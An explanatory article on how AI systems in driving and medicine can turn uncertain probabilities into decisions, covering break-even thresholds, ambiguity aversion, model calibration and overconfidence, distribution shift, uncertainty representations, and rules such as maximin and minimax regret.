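# When an AI system should act cautiously instead of trusting its best estimate: decision rules under model uncertainty in driving and medicine

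## The choice between acting on an estimate and acting cautiously

Decision-making under model uncertainty means choosing an action when the probability guiding the choice may itself be wrong. Economists and statisticians have worked on this problem for a century, and it now arises in AI systems that drive cars or advise on medical treatment. These systems use a model, usually a neural network trained on past cases, to estimate the probability that an object on the road is a person or that a patient has a certain disease. Engineers and clinicians need a rule that turns this probability into an action. The simplest rule treats the probability as correct, and a single probability used in this way is called a point estimate. The alternative is to allow for error in the probability and sometimes take a conservative action, which limits the harm if the model is wrong but usually gives a worse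 result than acting on the estimate if the model is right.

Suppose a car is driving along a city street at night and its model gives a 0.5% probability that an object ahead is a person. The remaining 99.5% covers plastic bags, shadows and sensor noise. The car can hold its speed or brake.

The figure is invented, but a similar situation has occurred. In March 2018 a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The Board gave the human operator's distraction as the probable cause. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation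 Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature of Uber's system called "action suppression", which delayed any planned braking by one second so that the car would not make violent manoeuvres after false alarms.

### A model with two actions

A small table of losses is enough to state the problem exactly. The units are arbitrary.

| Action | Object is a person | Object is not a person |
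|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Conservative action (brake) | 1 | 1 |

The 1 stands for delay, discomfort and the small risk of being hit from behind. A realistic figure for hitting someone would be far more than 100 times that, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying every entry by the same positive factor doesn't change any decision.

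The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the object is a person, proceeding has an expected loss of 100 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 100p, and braking has an expected loss of 1 whatever p is. The two are equal at p = 1%, the break-even probability. In general, the break-even probability is the loss from acting cautiously divided by the loss that caution prevents. At the model's estimate of 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.5 for proceeding and 1 for braking, so acting on the point estimate means proceeding.

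The loss averted is the part of the loss that the precaution prevents, so a less effective precaution needs a more likely hazard to justify it. If braking only softened the impact, so that a loss of 40 remained whenever the object was a person, it would avert 60 of the 100 and the break-even probability would rise to 1/60, or about 1.7%.

Meteorologists have used the same model since the 1960s to decide when to act on a warning. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from NOAA, the US weather agency, gives the same threshold, with the best probability at which to act equal to the ratio of cost to loss. In an example from *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the threshold is 10%. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) applies the model to storms and mentions medical diagnosis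 as another case. It also shows that if forecasts have no skill, the user should consider only how often the event occurs, always taking the precaution if that frequency exceeds the cost-loss ratio and never taking it if the frequency is lower.

A break-even probability of 1% conflicts with a common default in computer vision, where an image classifier gives each class of object a probability and the standard rule picks the most probable class. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Should AI See?* that this rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, because only then does it minimise expected loss. In their example, a classifier gives 60% to "street" and 40% to "dog". Mistaking a dog for street has a loss of 2, and the reverse mistake has a loss of 1. Choosing "street" then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and choosing "dog" has one of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so "dog" is the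 better choice even though it is less probable. Under the standard rule, a car that distinguished only "person" from "not a person" would ignore the object until the probability of a person passed 50%.

Raising the penalty for missing a person makes the classifier miss fewer people but also mistake other things for people more often. Chan and colleagues note that a car tuned too far in this direction would brake too often to be practical. It is an open question who should set the penalties. Chan and colleagues asked the public in an online survey, which drew 5,045 proposals, and took no position on whether anyone should use the answers in a car.

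### Risk and ambiguity

All of this treats the 0.5% as known. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people can deduce probabilities, as with dice, or measure them from frequencies, and "uncertainty" for situations where they can do neither. Today, uncertainty about which probabilities are right is more often called ambiguity. The term comes from the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, who informally described it as "a quality depending on the amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information" (quoted in Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*).

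Ellsberg explained the difference with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A player wins $100 for drawing a named colour. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the 50:50 urn for either colour. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because together they imply that red and black each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

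His better-known version uses a single urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and a bet pays $100 if it names the ball's color. Given a choice between betting on red and betting on black, people tend to choose red, which has a known chance of one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", they tend to choose "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds. The second pair of bets only adds yellow to both options in the first, so someone who thought red more likely than black should have chosen "red or yellow".

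These were thought experiments in 1961, but experimenters have since found the same pattern, known as ambiguity aversion, in students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. However, Machina and Siniscalchi report that several teams found it shrank considerably when subjects priced each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, treat it as only a secondary phenomenon.

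Urn bets offer a fair chance of a prize, whereas the car faces a small chance of a large loss. In experiments, people are averse to ambiguity about a small chance of suffering a loss but tend to welcome ambiguity about a small chance of escaping one. An unknown probability near zero has more room to be higher than lower, which would make the loss more likely in the first case and the escape more likely in the second. In one such study, actuaries pricing insurance were averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, and less so as the losses became more likely. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described people's general habit of acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without expecting the worst. A driver with that habit might hold a best estimate of 0.5% and brake as if it were 1% or more.

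A dislike of large losses can justify caution even when every probability is known, so it is distinct from ambiguity aversion. Stephenson gives an example with no ambiguity, in which a harmful event has a 1/30 chance of occurring each day, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, and forecasts of moderate skill are issued for a month. Warnings tuned to minimise the expected loss raise a false alarm on 8% of the harmless days, compared with 23% for warnings tuned to limit the total loss in bad months.

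### Chance and lack of knowledge

Machine-learning researchers draw a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and which more information does not remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and would shrink with more information. According to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in this field usually means uncertainty about the trained model's parameters, which more training data would reduce.

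Ellsberg's urns involve both sorts of uncertainty. Drawing a ball from the 50:50 urn is a matter of chance, while the mix of balls in the other urn is a fact that anyone could check by emptying it. On the road, whether the object is a person is also a fact, which the car could learn by looking more carefully. Whether a person at the kerb will step out is closer to chance.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too simple, because researchers have used each word for several different quantities. It starts from the decision instead and measures uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under one's current beliefs. For the car, this loss is 0.5 when p is 0.5%, and it never exceeds 1 because braking is always available. The paper also warns that an action can be optimal under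 beliefs that are badly wrong, so its optimality is no evidence that those beliefs match reality. This warning applies to everything computed above.

### Calibration

One way to check a model's probabilities is to compare them with outcomes. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match the observed frequencies. For example, of the cases to which it gives a 10% probability, 10% turn out positive. If Y = 1 marks a positive case and f(X) is the model's forecast from data X, calibration means that P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value p that the model gives.

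Suppose the car's model is calibrated and gives each of 2,000 objects a 0.5% probability of being a person. About 10 of them are people. Using the losses in the table, proceeding every time gives a total loss of about 10 × 100 = 1,000, while braking every time gives 2,000, so proceeding is the better policy for the group.

Objects given the same forecast may still differ greatly in risk, though. For example, 80 of the objects might be half hidden behind parked cars, with 8 people among them, while the other 1,920 objects include only 2 people. The 0.5% forecast is still calibrated over all 2,000 objects, but 10% of the half-hidden ones are people. Braking for those 80 and proceeding otherwise would reduce the total loss from 1,000 to 80 + 200 = 280. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that, under certain assumptions, calibration can ensure good decisions when the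 uncertainty is due to chance, but that it doesn't show how far the forecast for a particular case is from the truth.

### The mean and the most probable value

Now let the designer doubt the 0.5% explicitly. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it is the true figure for a scene like this one, and a 10% chance that the model has failed in some way and the true figure is 10%. The probability on which she should base an expected-loss calculation is the mean of the two, weighted by her confidence in each:

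0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.45% + 1% = 1.45%

Proceeding now has an expected loss of 1.45, against 1 for braking. A system that follows expected utility, the ordinary rule of picking the action with the best average outcome, would therefore brake, without needing a special principle for doubtful probabilities. The most probable figure is still 0.5%, which is below break-even, so a system that acted on it would proceed and ignore the scenario that supplies about two thirds of the hazard.

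The mean is the right summary because the expected loss of proceeding rises linearly with p, so averaging the losses over both scenarios gives the same result as calculating the loss from the average probability. A little doubt is also enough to reverse the decision. With an alternative figure of 10%, the mean reaches break-even when the chance of model failure is about 5.3%. If the chance of failure stays at 10%, an alternative figure of 5.5% is enough to bring the mean to break-even.

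*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a similar argument about catastrophes, using the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as a test case. When an expert calculates a tiny probability, the result is the probability if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the theory, the modelling or the arithmetic is much larger than the calculated figure, the figure is suspect. The car's 0.5% is far less extreme, but it too holds only if the model works in the scene at hand.

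Doubt about an estimate does not always favour caution. If the true figure were equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.8%, the mean would be 0.5% and the car should proceed as before. In the designer's case, the mean moved because the doubt was lopsided. Doubt about small probabilities tends to be lopsided, because a figure of 0.5% can be too high by at most half a percentage point but too low by much more. When the point estimate is above break-even, doubt can instead lower the mean enough to justify proceeding.

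Under expected utility, the spread of the possible figures also matters when there is time to learn more. Suppose the car could find out, before acting, which of the designer's two figures applies. Nine times in ten it would proceed at an expected loss of 0.5, and one time in ten it would brake at a loss of 1, for an average of 0.55. Braking at once has a loss of 1, so the information would reduce the expected loss by 0.45. Slowing slightly for a better look could be the best choice if the loss from slowing were less than that. If both figures lay on the same side of break-even, the information would have no value because it would not change the decision.

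The remaining case is when a system must choose now and cannot get more information. Suppose two cars' models both give a probability of 0.8%. For the first car, engineers have measured the frequency over a great many similar scenes. For the second, the evidence shows only that the probability lies between 0.1% and 5%, and the designer's rough weights over that range average 0.8%. The range of probabilities that the evidence leaves open is called an ambiguity set, and this one extends well past the break-even probability. Under expected utility, both cars should proceed, at an expected loss of 0.8. Knight would have agreed, since he held that in a single instance there is "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". Most people who faced Ellsberg's urns, however, chose as if there were a difference. Several decision rules also distinguish the two,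 but it is still disputed whether it is rational for doubt about a probability to count for anything beyond its effect on the mean.

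## Why a model's stated confidence can be wrong, and how the doubt is represented

Both the second car's range of 0.1% to 5% and the designer's suspicion that 0.5% may be too low need a basis. A model's stated confidence is the probability it attaches to its own answer, and researchers usually measure how poorly calibrated it is with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group similar forecasts, measure the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example in which half the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the event happens in 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The gap is 0.2 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.2.

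That error doesn't affect someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, because correcting the forecasts would leave each of them on the same side of 50%. A far smaller error can change whether the car should brake. If 2% of the objects it rates as 0.5% likely to be people are in fact people, the error is only 1.5 percentage points, but the car should have braked for every one of those objects.

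### Overconfidence after training

Training raises the probability a network gives to the correct label on each training example, and keeps raising it after the network already gets the example right. A network large enough to memorise its training data can end up giving nearly 100% to the correct label on every one of those examples. It then gives similarly high probabilities to its predictions on new cases, where it is less accurate. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls this the usual explanation for overconfidence but adds that some simple classifiers, including logistic regression, are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

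In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of the time were systematically overconfident, and that temperature scaling was a simple and effective remedy, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) recounts. The method divides a network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this means dividing the logarithm of the odds by the temperature. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of held-out cases. A temperature of 1.2 would raise the car's 0.5% to 1.2%, which is enough to make it brake. But the order of the forecasts would stay the same, so scaling could not repair a model that gives a plastic bag a higher probability of being a person than it gives an actual pedestrian. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that calibration in general cannot fix ranking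 errors on its own.

Newer networks can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found that the three most recent were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. On four sets of medical images, however, ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet were both better calibrated than the transformers. Recalibration also helped less with images of breast cancer, retinal disease and pneumonia than with photographs. A designer therefore cannot infer the size or direction of a model's calibration error from its age or accuracy, and has to measure it on the task at hand.

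### Distribution shift

Even a careful measurement of calibration describes only the cases used to make it. Using a model on cases that differ from those, which is called distribution shift, usually raises its confidence relative to its accuracy. Hekler and colleagues added fog, snow, blur and other corruptions to the ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Calibration error grew with severity in the older networks but shrank in the newer ones, because the shift offset their initial underconfidence.

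Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence in advance, which may be why it made calibration worse under severe shift. For a newer network called EVA, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth. On skin images, calibration worsened along with accuracy for every type of network the team tested, including the newer ones. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, however, found that temperature scaling improved calibration on outside data even more than on the original data.

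### Inputs of a kind never seen

A classifier divides 100% probability among the classes it knows, even when the object belongs to none of them. Many networks use rectified linear units, which make each class's raw score a piecewise linear function of the input. Far enough from the training data, the gap between the scores generally grows in proportion to distance, so the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. According to the 2025 review, researchers consider this a core reason for overconfidence on such inputs.

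Some models become less certain on unfamiliar inputs. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors built for ordinary photographs on other kinds of image, including tattoos. On the tattoos, a standard measure of detection quality fell by about 76% for the detector Faster R-CNN and by 69% for another, RT-DETRx. The entropy of Faster R-CNN's output, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities, nearly doubled from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETRx's entropy barely changed, so an engineer monitoring it would have had little warning that detection quality had dropped by a similar amount.

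### Too few examples of rare harms

A model can estimate the probability of a harm as zero if that harm never appears in its data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car that plans its route from a fixed set of records. A short route through three hazardous squares has a better average result than a longer detour, but it ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. If the squares are equally dangerous, each has a crash probability of about 10%, and ten recorded visits to a square would include no crash about a third of the time.

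As long as the records contained no crashes, the estimated probability of a crash was 0 and the car took the short route. It did so even when the team programmed it to weigh its worst outcomes heavily, because an estimate of 0 left no bad outcome to weigh. A version that used a range of crash probabilities never crashed, however few observations it had. The simulation is highly simplified, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare harm.

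### Language models

A language model can write its confidence as part of its answer, as a percentage or in words such as "probably". The model generates this statement as text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

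Larger models can be badly overconfident too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. The team removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model had given itself an average 61.7% chance of solving each of the other 87, and it solved nine (10.3%).

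| Stated probability | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's confidence figures were far too high, but they still helped distinguish solved problems from unsolved ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher figure about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The selection of problems probably widened the gap between the model's confidence and its actual success rate, because a list of problems that a model rates highly will include many that it has overrated.

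Easier questions with known answers give a better picture. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. It scored them by the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, while five models scored worse than random guessing would. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in every category of question. Neither study covered medical advice.

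Language models may already contain the information needed to state their confidence more accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity encodes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal accuracy signal reduced calibration error in every model tested.

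### Representing the doubt

Once a designer accepts that 0.5% may be wrong, she needs a way to record how wrong it could be. The simplest is an interval around the probability. Suppose a car has passed a certain spot k times without a crash. If the crash probability is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)^k, which is highest at p = 0. One method, which Löhr and colleagues use, keeps every p that makes the record at least some fraction α as likely as the best-fitting value does. Here that gives

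(1 − p)^k ≥ α, or p ≤ 1 − α^(1/k).

With α = 5%, ten clean passes leave an interval from 0 to 26%. It takes 299 clean passes to bring the upper end below the car's break-even probability of 1%. The interval rests on the assumption that future passes will resemble past ones. Its width also depends on α, which someone has to choose. With α = 50%, the upper end after ten passes would be 6.7%.

A common way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of the same design with different random starting settings, trained on the data in different orders. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement is the measure of doubt. Five networks that all give 0.5% have the same average as four that give 0.1% and one that gives 2.1%, but only the disagreement in the second group indicates doubt about the model. An error that all the networks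 share does not show up as disagreement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that highly correlated networks produce narrow estimates of uncertainty around a prediction that may be wrong.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found such an ensemble in published software for training robots in simulation. The members' disagreement was a good guide to which predictions had larger errors, but it was far smaller than the errors themselves. At 100 steps ahead, the true value lay within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated forecast. The five members shared most of their network, and at each step the software fed all of them the same average prediction, which stopped their differences from building up. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the 4.6% to 33%. The test covered only one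 robot and one dataset.

Ensemble members may also disagree only because they started from different random values. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this for a linear model with more parameters than the data can determine. Training leaves the undetermined part of each member at its starting values, so the amount of disagreement depends on how widely the programmer scattered those values. It can be larger or smaller than the real uncertainty by any factor.

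A designer can also represent the doubt as a full distribution over probabilities. The designer did this with just two probabilities when she gave 90% weight to 0.5% and 10% weight to 10%. A Bayesian neural network assigns weights to the possible settings of its parameters, while an evidential network outputs the distribution directly. For a yes-or-no question, this is often a beta distribution, which can be read roughly as a record of past cases. Records of one person in 200 cases and ten in 2,000 both give a mean of 0.5%, but the standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points for the first and 0.16 for the second.

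Researchers often split the total variance of the outcome into chance and doubt about the model. If p̄ is the mean of p, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The last term is the part of the total that comes from doubt about the model. In the designer's example, it is only about 6% of the total, yet this doubt reverses her decision, so a small share doesn't prove that the doubt is unimportant.

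A distribution over probabilities is also hard to check, because it eventually becomes clear whether an object was a person, but the probability that it was one is never observed. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, cite analyses showing that the spread output by evidential networks depends heavily on a training setting, so the spread is meaningful only for comparing one case with another.

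A credal set is an ambiguity set of probability distributions with no weights attached. For two outcomes, it is an interval. With more outcomes, it can express doubts that separate intervals cannot, for example that "person" and "cyclist" together have at most a 2% chance, however that chance divides between them. In principle, the set contains the predictions of every model that explains the training data nearly as well as the best one. No one can search all possible networks, so most methods rely on a few trained ones and have the same faults as ensembles. When Löhr and colleagues corrupted images of blood cells, the sets from earlier methods barely grew even though accuracy fell sharply.

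Their own method counts the training examples near the new case x, giving more weight to closer ones. With e(x) as the weighted total and p̂ as the class frequencies among those examples, the set contains every distribution p for which

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e(x),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A case unlike anything in training has a small e(x) and so a large set. The sets grew as accuracy fell, but they depend on how well the network judges similarity, and they come with no formal guarantee. A credal set also doesn't say whether 0.1% or 5% is more plausible, so there is no mean to put into an expected-loss calculation.

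The last representation is a ball of distributions, the set of all distributions within a chosen distance of the frequencies in the training data. Engineers then plan for the worst distribution in the ball, a method called distributionally robust optimisation. In a simple version, each recorded case may count for up to c times its normal share. If 10 of 2,000 recorded objects were people, c = 2 allows a frequency of up to 1%, the car's break-even probability, and c = 10 allows up to 5%. Reweighting cannot add cases that nobody recorded. If the data contain no crashes, the highest crash frequency in the ball is still zero, which is why Löhr and colleagues' risk-averse car drove into the hazard. The KL set avoids this problem because it can give some probability to outcomes missing from the records.

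### When the estimate of doubt is wrong too

All of these estimates rely on models or assumptions of their own, so they can fail on the same inputs as the original forecast. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with an ensemble of networks trained on artificial data. One part of the curve had almost no noise but changed too rapidly for the networks to follow. They all smoothed it in much the same way, so their predictions were similar and the estimated model uncertainty was low. The ensemble wrongly counted the error as noise. Another model added to estimate the error in the uncertainty estimate could fail in the same way.

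Uncertainty scores can become worse at picking out errors when the data shift. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested this on chest X-ray findings that a model had not flagged. The simplest score was the model's margin, roughly how far its output is from the point where its answer would change. On data from the source it was tuned on, the score separated missed findings from correct decisions with an AUROC of 0.830. On data from another hospital, the AUROC fell to 0.697, while the share of unflagged findings that were errors rose from 3.4% to 11.3%. Adding saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence the output, made almost no difference. For flagged findings, the margin separated errors from correct decisions poorly at every site, with an AUROC between 0.607 and 0.685.

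A test with more severe shifts had a similar result. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to images that a model had to divide into regions. The model's overlap with the correct regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.764 to 0.186, while the uncertainty score's AUROC for finding wrong pixels fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. The score declined less than the model's accuracy did, but that was little help when most pixels were wrong.

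An uncertainty score can also fail by flagging everything. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* describes a model that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals. On an outside dataset, the model's uncertainty score was close to the maximum for all 40 people and had almost no correlation with its performance on each person. A system that switched to a fallback when this score was high would have used the fallback constantly.

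The results for recognising unfamiliar inputs also vary. One popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, it separated familiar prostate scans from unfamiliar ones without error. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), however, confidence from dropout and from evidential networks hardly changed when the researchers added heavy noise to six datasets, though they were promoting a rival method. Even a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether the forecast is wrong. According to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a shift in the inputs can change either the warning signal or the errors without changing the other.

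Evidence from outside the model can limit the regress. Outcomes from the new hospital or city are the most direct check, but they arrive late and contain few rare harms. Comparing the model's answers with those of models built differently can help sooner. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at the 5% of answers on which a language model was most consistent with itself and found that other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Models trained on similar data can still share a mistake, so at some point a person has to decide how wide the range of doubt should be, by setting α in the credal set or c in the ball.

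## Rules for choosing when the probability is not known

A range of probabilities gives a range of expected losses, so an ambiguity set alone does not determine which action to choose. If the probability that the object ahead is a person lies between L and U, the expected loss of proceeding lies between 100L and 100U, while the expected loss of braking is 1 whatever the probability. With a range of 0.1% to 1.5%, the expected loss of proceeding is between 0.1 and 1.5, so proceeding could be better or worse than braking.

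When the whole range of probabilities lies on one side of the 1% break-even probability, one action is better whichever probability is right. Decision theorists say that this action dominates the other, and they agree that a choice should respect dominance, according to Manski (2026) in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. They disagree about what to do when the break-even probability falls inside the range. Most write their rules in terms of utility, where higher is better, so "maximin" means choosing the action with the highest minimum utility. The car's table lists losses, so here it means choosing the action with the smallest maximum loss.

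### Planning for the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule in work that he published between 1939 and 1950. It ranks each action by its worst outcome and uses no probabilities. If loss(a, s) is the loss from action a in state s, the rule selects the action that achieves

min over a of [ max over s of loss(a, s) ].

The two states are "person" and "not a person". The worst possible loss is 100 if the car proceeds and 1 if it brakes, so it brakes. It would brake even if engineers knew that the probability of a person was one in a million.

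Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler applied the worst case to the probabilities instead of the outcomes. Their rule, maximin expected utility, appeared in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). The decision-maker works out the expected loss of each action under every probability in the ambiguity set P, and then chooses the action whose highest expected loss is smallest:

min over a of [ max over p in P of E_p[loss(a)] ],

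where E_p is the average under the probability p.

For the car, the least favourable probability is the upper end of the range, U, so the highest expected loss is 100U for proceeding and 1 for braking. The car brakes whenever U is above 1%, regardless of the lower end or the model's point estimate. The highest expected loss of proceeding is 1.5 for a range of 0.1% to 1.5% and 3 for a range of 0.1% to 3%, so the car brakes in both cases. It would proceed if engineers could narrow the range to 0.1% to 0.9%.

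The rule also matches the usual choices between bets on Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. The urn might contain no black balls, so a bet on red has a better worst case than a bet on black. It might also contain no yellow balls, so a bet on "black or yellow" has a better worst case than a bet on "red or yellow".

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One condition is that a person who prefers one option to another still does after mixing each, in the same proportion, with the same guaranteed outcome. Another, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who likes two options equally likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's two-colour urn, for example, a fair coin toss between betting on red and betting on black wins half the time whatever the mix of balls, so it removes the ambiguity. They proved that anyone who meets these conditions,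 along with some standard ones such as consistency of rankings, chooses as if planning for the worst probability in some set.

Engineers usually arrive at the same rule from the data. Distributionally robust optimisation goes back to Herbert Scarf's work of 1958 on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are available. In the form based on a ball of distributions, which the previous section introduced, the rule is

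min over a of [ max over p with D(p, q) ≤ η of E_p[loss(a)] ].

Here q is the distribution in the data, D measures how far p is from q, and η is the radius of the ball. When D is relative entropy (the KL measure from the previous section), this rule is a special case of maximin expected utility, as Strzalecki (2011) notes in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*.

Suppose the estimated probability that a person is present is 0.5%. A ball with a radius of 0.0019 includes probabilities up to 1%, one of 0.0065 up to 1.5%, and one of 0.029 up to 3%. The car therefore brakes at any radius above about 0.0019. Few engineers would know intuitively whether that radius allows for a lot of error or a little, so they would have to translate it back into probabilities.

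### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed a different use of the worst case in 1951, in an article about Wald's theory. The regret of an action is the amount by which it falls short of the best action available, given the true probability:

regret(a, p) = E_p[loss(a)] − min over b of E_p[loss(b)].

Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret over the ambiguity set is smallest.

In the earlier range of 0.1% to 1.5%, proceeding has its largest regret when the true probability is 1.5%. Its expected loss is then 1.5, compared with a loss of 1 for braking, so its regret is 0.5. Braking has its largest regret when the true probability is 0.1%. Proceeding then has an expected loss of only 0.1, so the regret of braking is 0.9. The car proceeds because that action has the smaller maximum regret. If the range is 0.1% to 3%, the maximum regret of proceeding rises to 2 while that of braking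 stays at 0.9, so the car brakes.

In general, the largest regret is 100U − 1 for proceeding and 1 − 100L for braking. The car should brake if

100U − 1 > 1 − 100L, which simplifies to (L + U)/2 > 1%.

Minimax regret therefore compares the midpoint of the range with the break-even probability. The midpoint is 0.8% for the first range and 1.55% for the second. The midpoint matters only because the rule gives equal weight to the largest possible mistake in each direction, so it need not be the most likely figure. The second car from the first section, with a range of 0.1% to 5%, would brake under both minimax regret and maximin expected utility, even though its mean of 0.8% favours proceeding.

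The result changes if the rule allows randomising. Suppose the car brakes with probability r. At a true probability of 1.5% its regret is 0.5 × (1 − r), because it errs only when it proceeds, and at 0.1% its regret is 0.9 × r. Raising r reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

0.5 × (1 − r) = 0.9 × r, so r = 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.36.

The car should brake about 36% of the time, which reduces its largest regret from 0.5 to 0.32. The probability of braking, r, equals the share of the range that lies above break-even, (U − 1%)/(U − L). For a range of 0.1% to 3%, r is 69%. Randomising doesn't help under maximin expected utility in this model, because any chance of proceeding raises the highest expected loss above 1.

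Manski gives an equivalent fraction for a planner who divides a population between two treatments of unknown effect, and argues that dividing it limits the damage from either kind of error. For a fleet of cars, the fraction would similarly be the share that brakes in scenes of this type.

Engineers can also use either worst-case rule to choose, before the data arrive, a policy for using them, which is how Wald set up the problem. Manski proved that the regret of such a policy equals the probability that it leads to the wrong action times the loss from that error. Suppose the true probability that an object is a person lies between 0.1% and 3%, and engineers will check 100 past objects of the same kind. Under their policy, the car brakes if at least one of the 100 was a person.

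If the true probability is 0.5%, the car should proceed, and braking would add 0.5 to the expected loss. There is a 39% chance that the records include a person and make the car brake, so the regret is about 0.20. If the true probability is 2%, the car should brake, and proceeding would add 1 to the expected loss. There is a 13% chance that the records include no one and the car proceeds, so the regret is 0.13. Over the whole range, the regret never exceeds about 0.20, compared with a maximum of 0.9 for always braking and 2 for always proceeding. A modest set of records can therefore reduce the largest regret more than randomising does, provided that the past objects resemble the new one.

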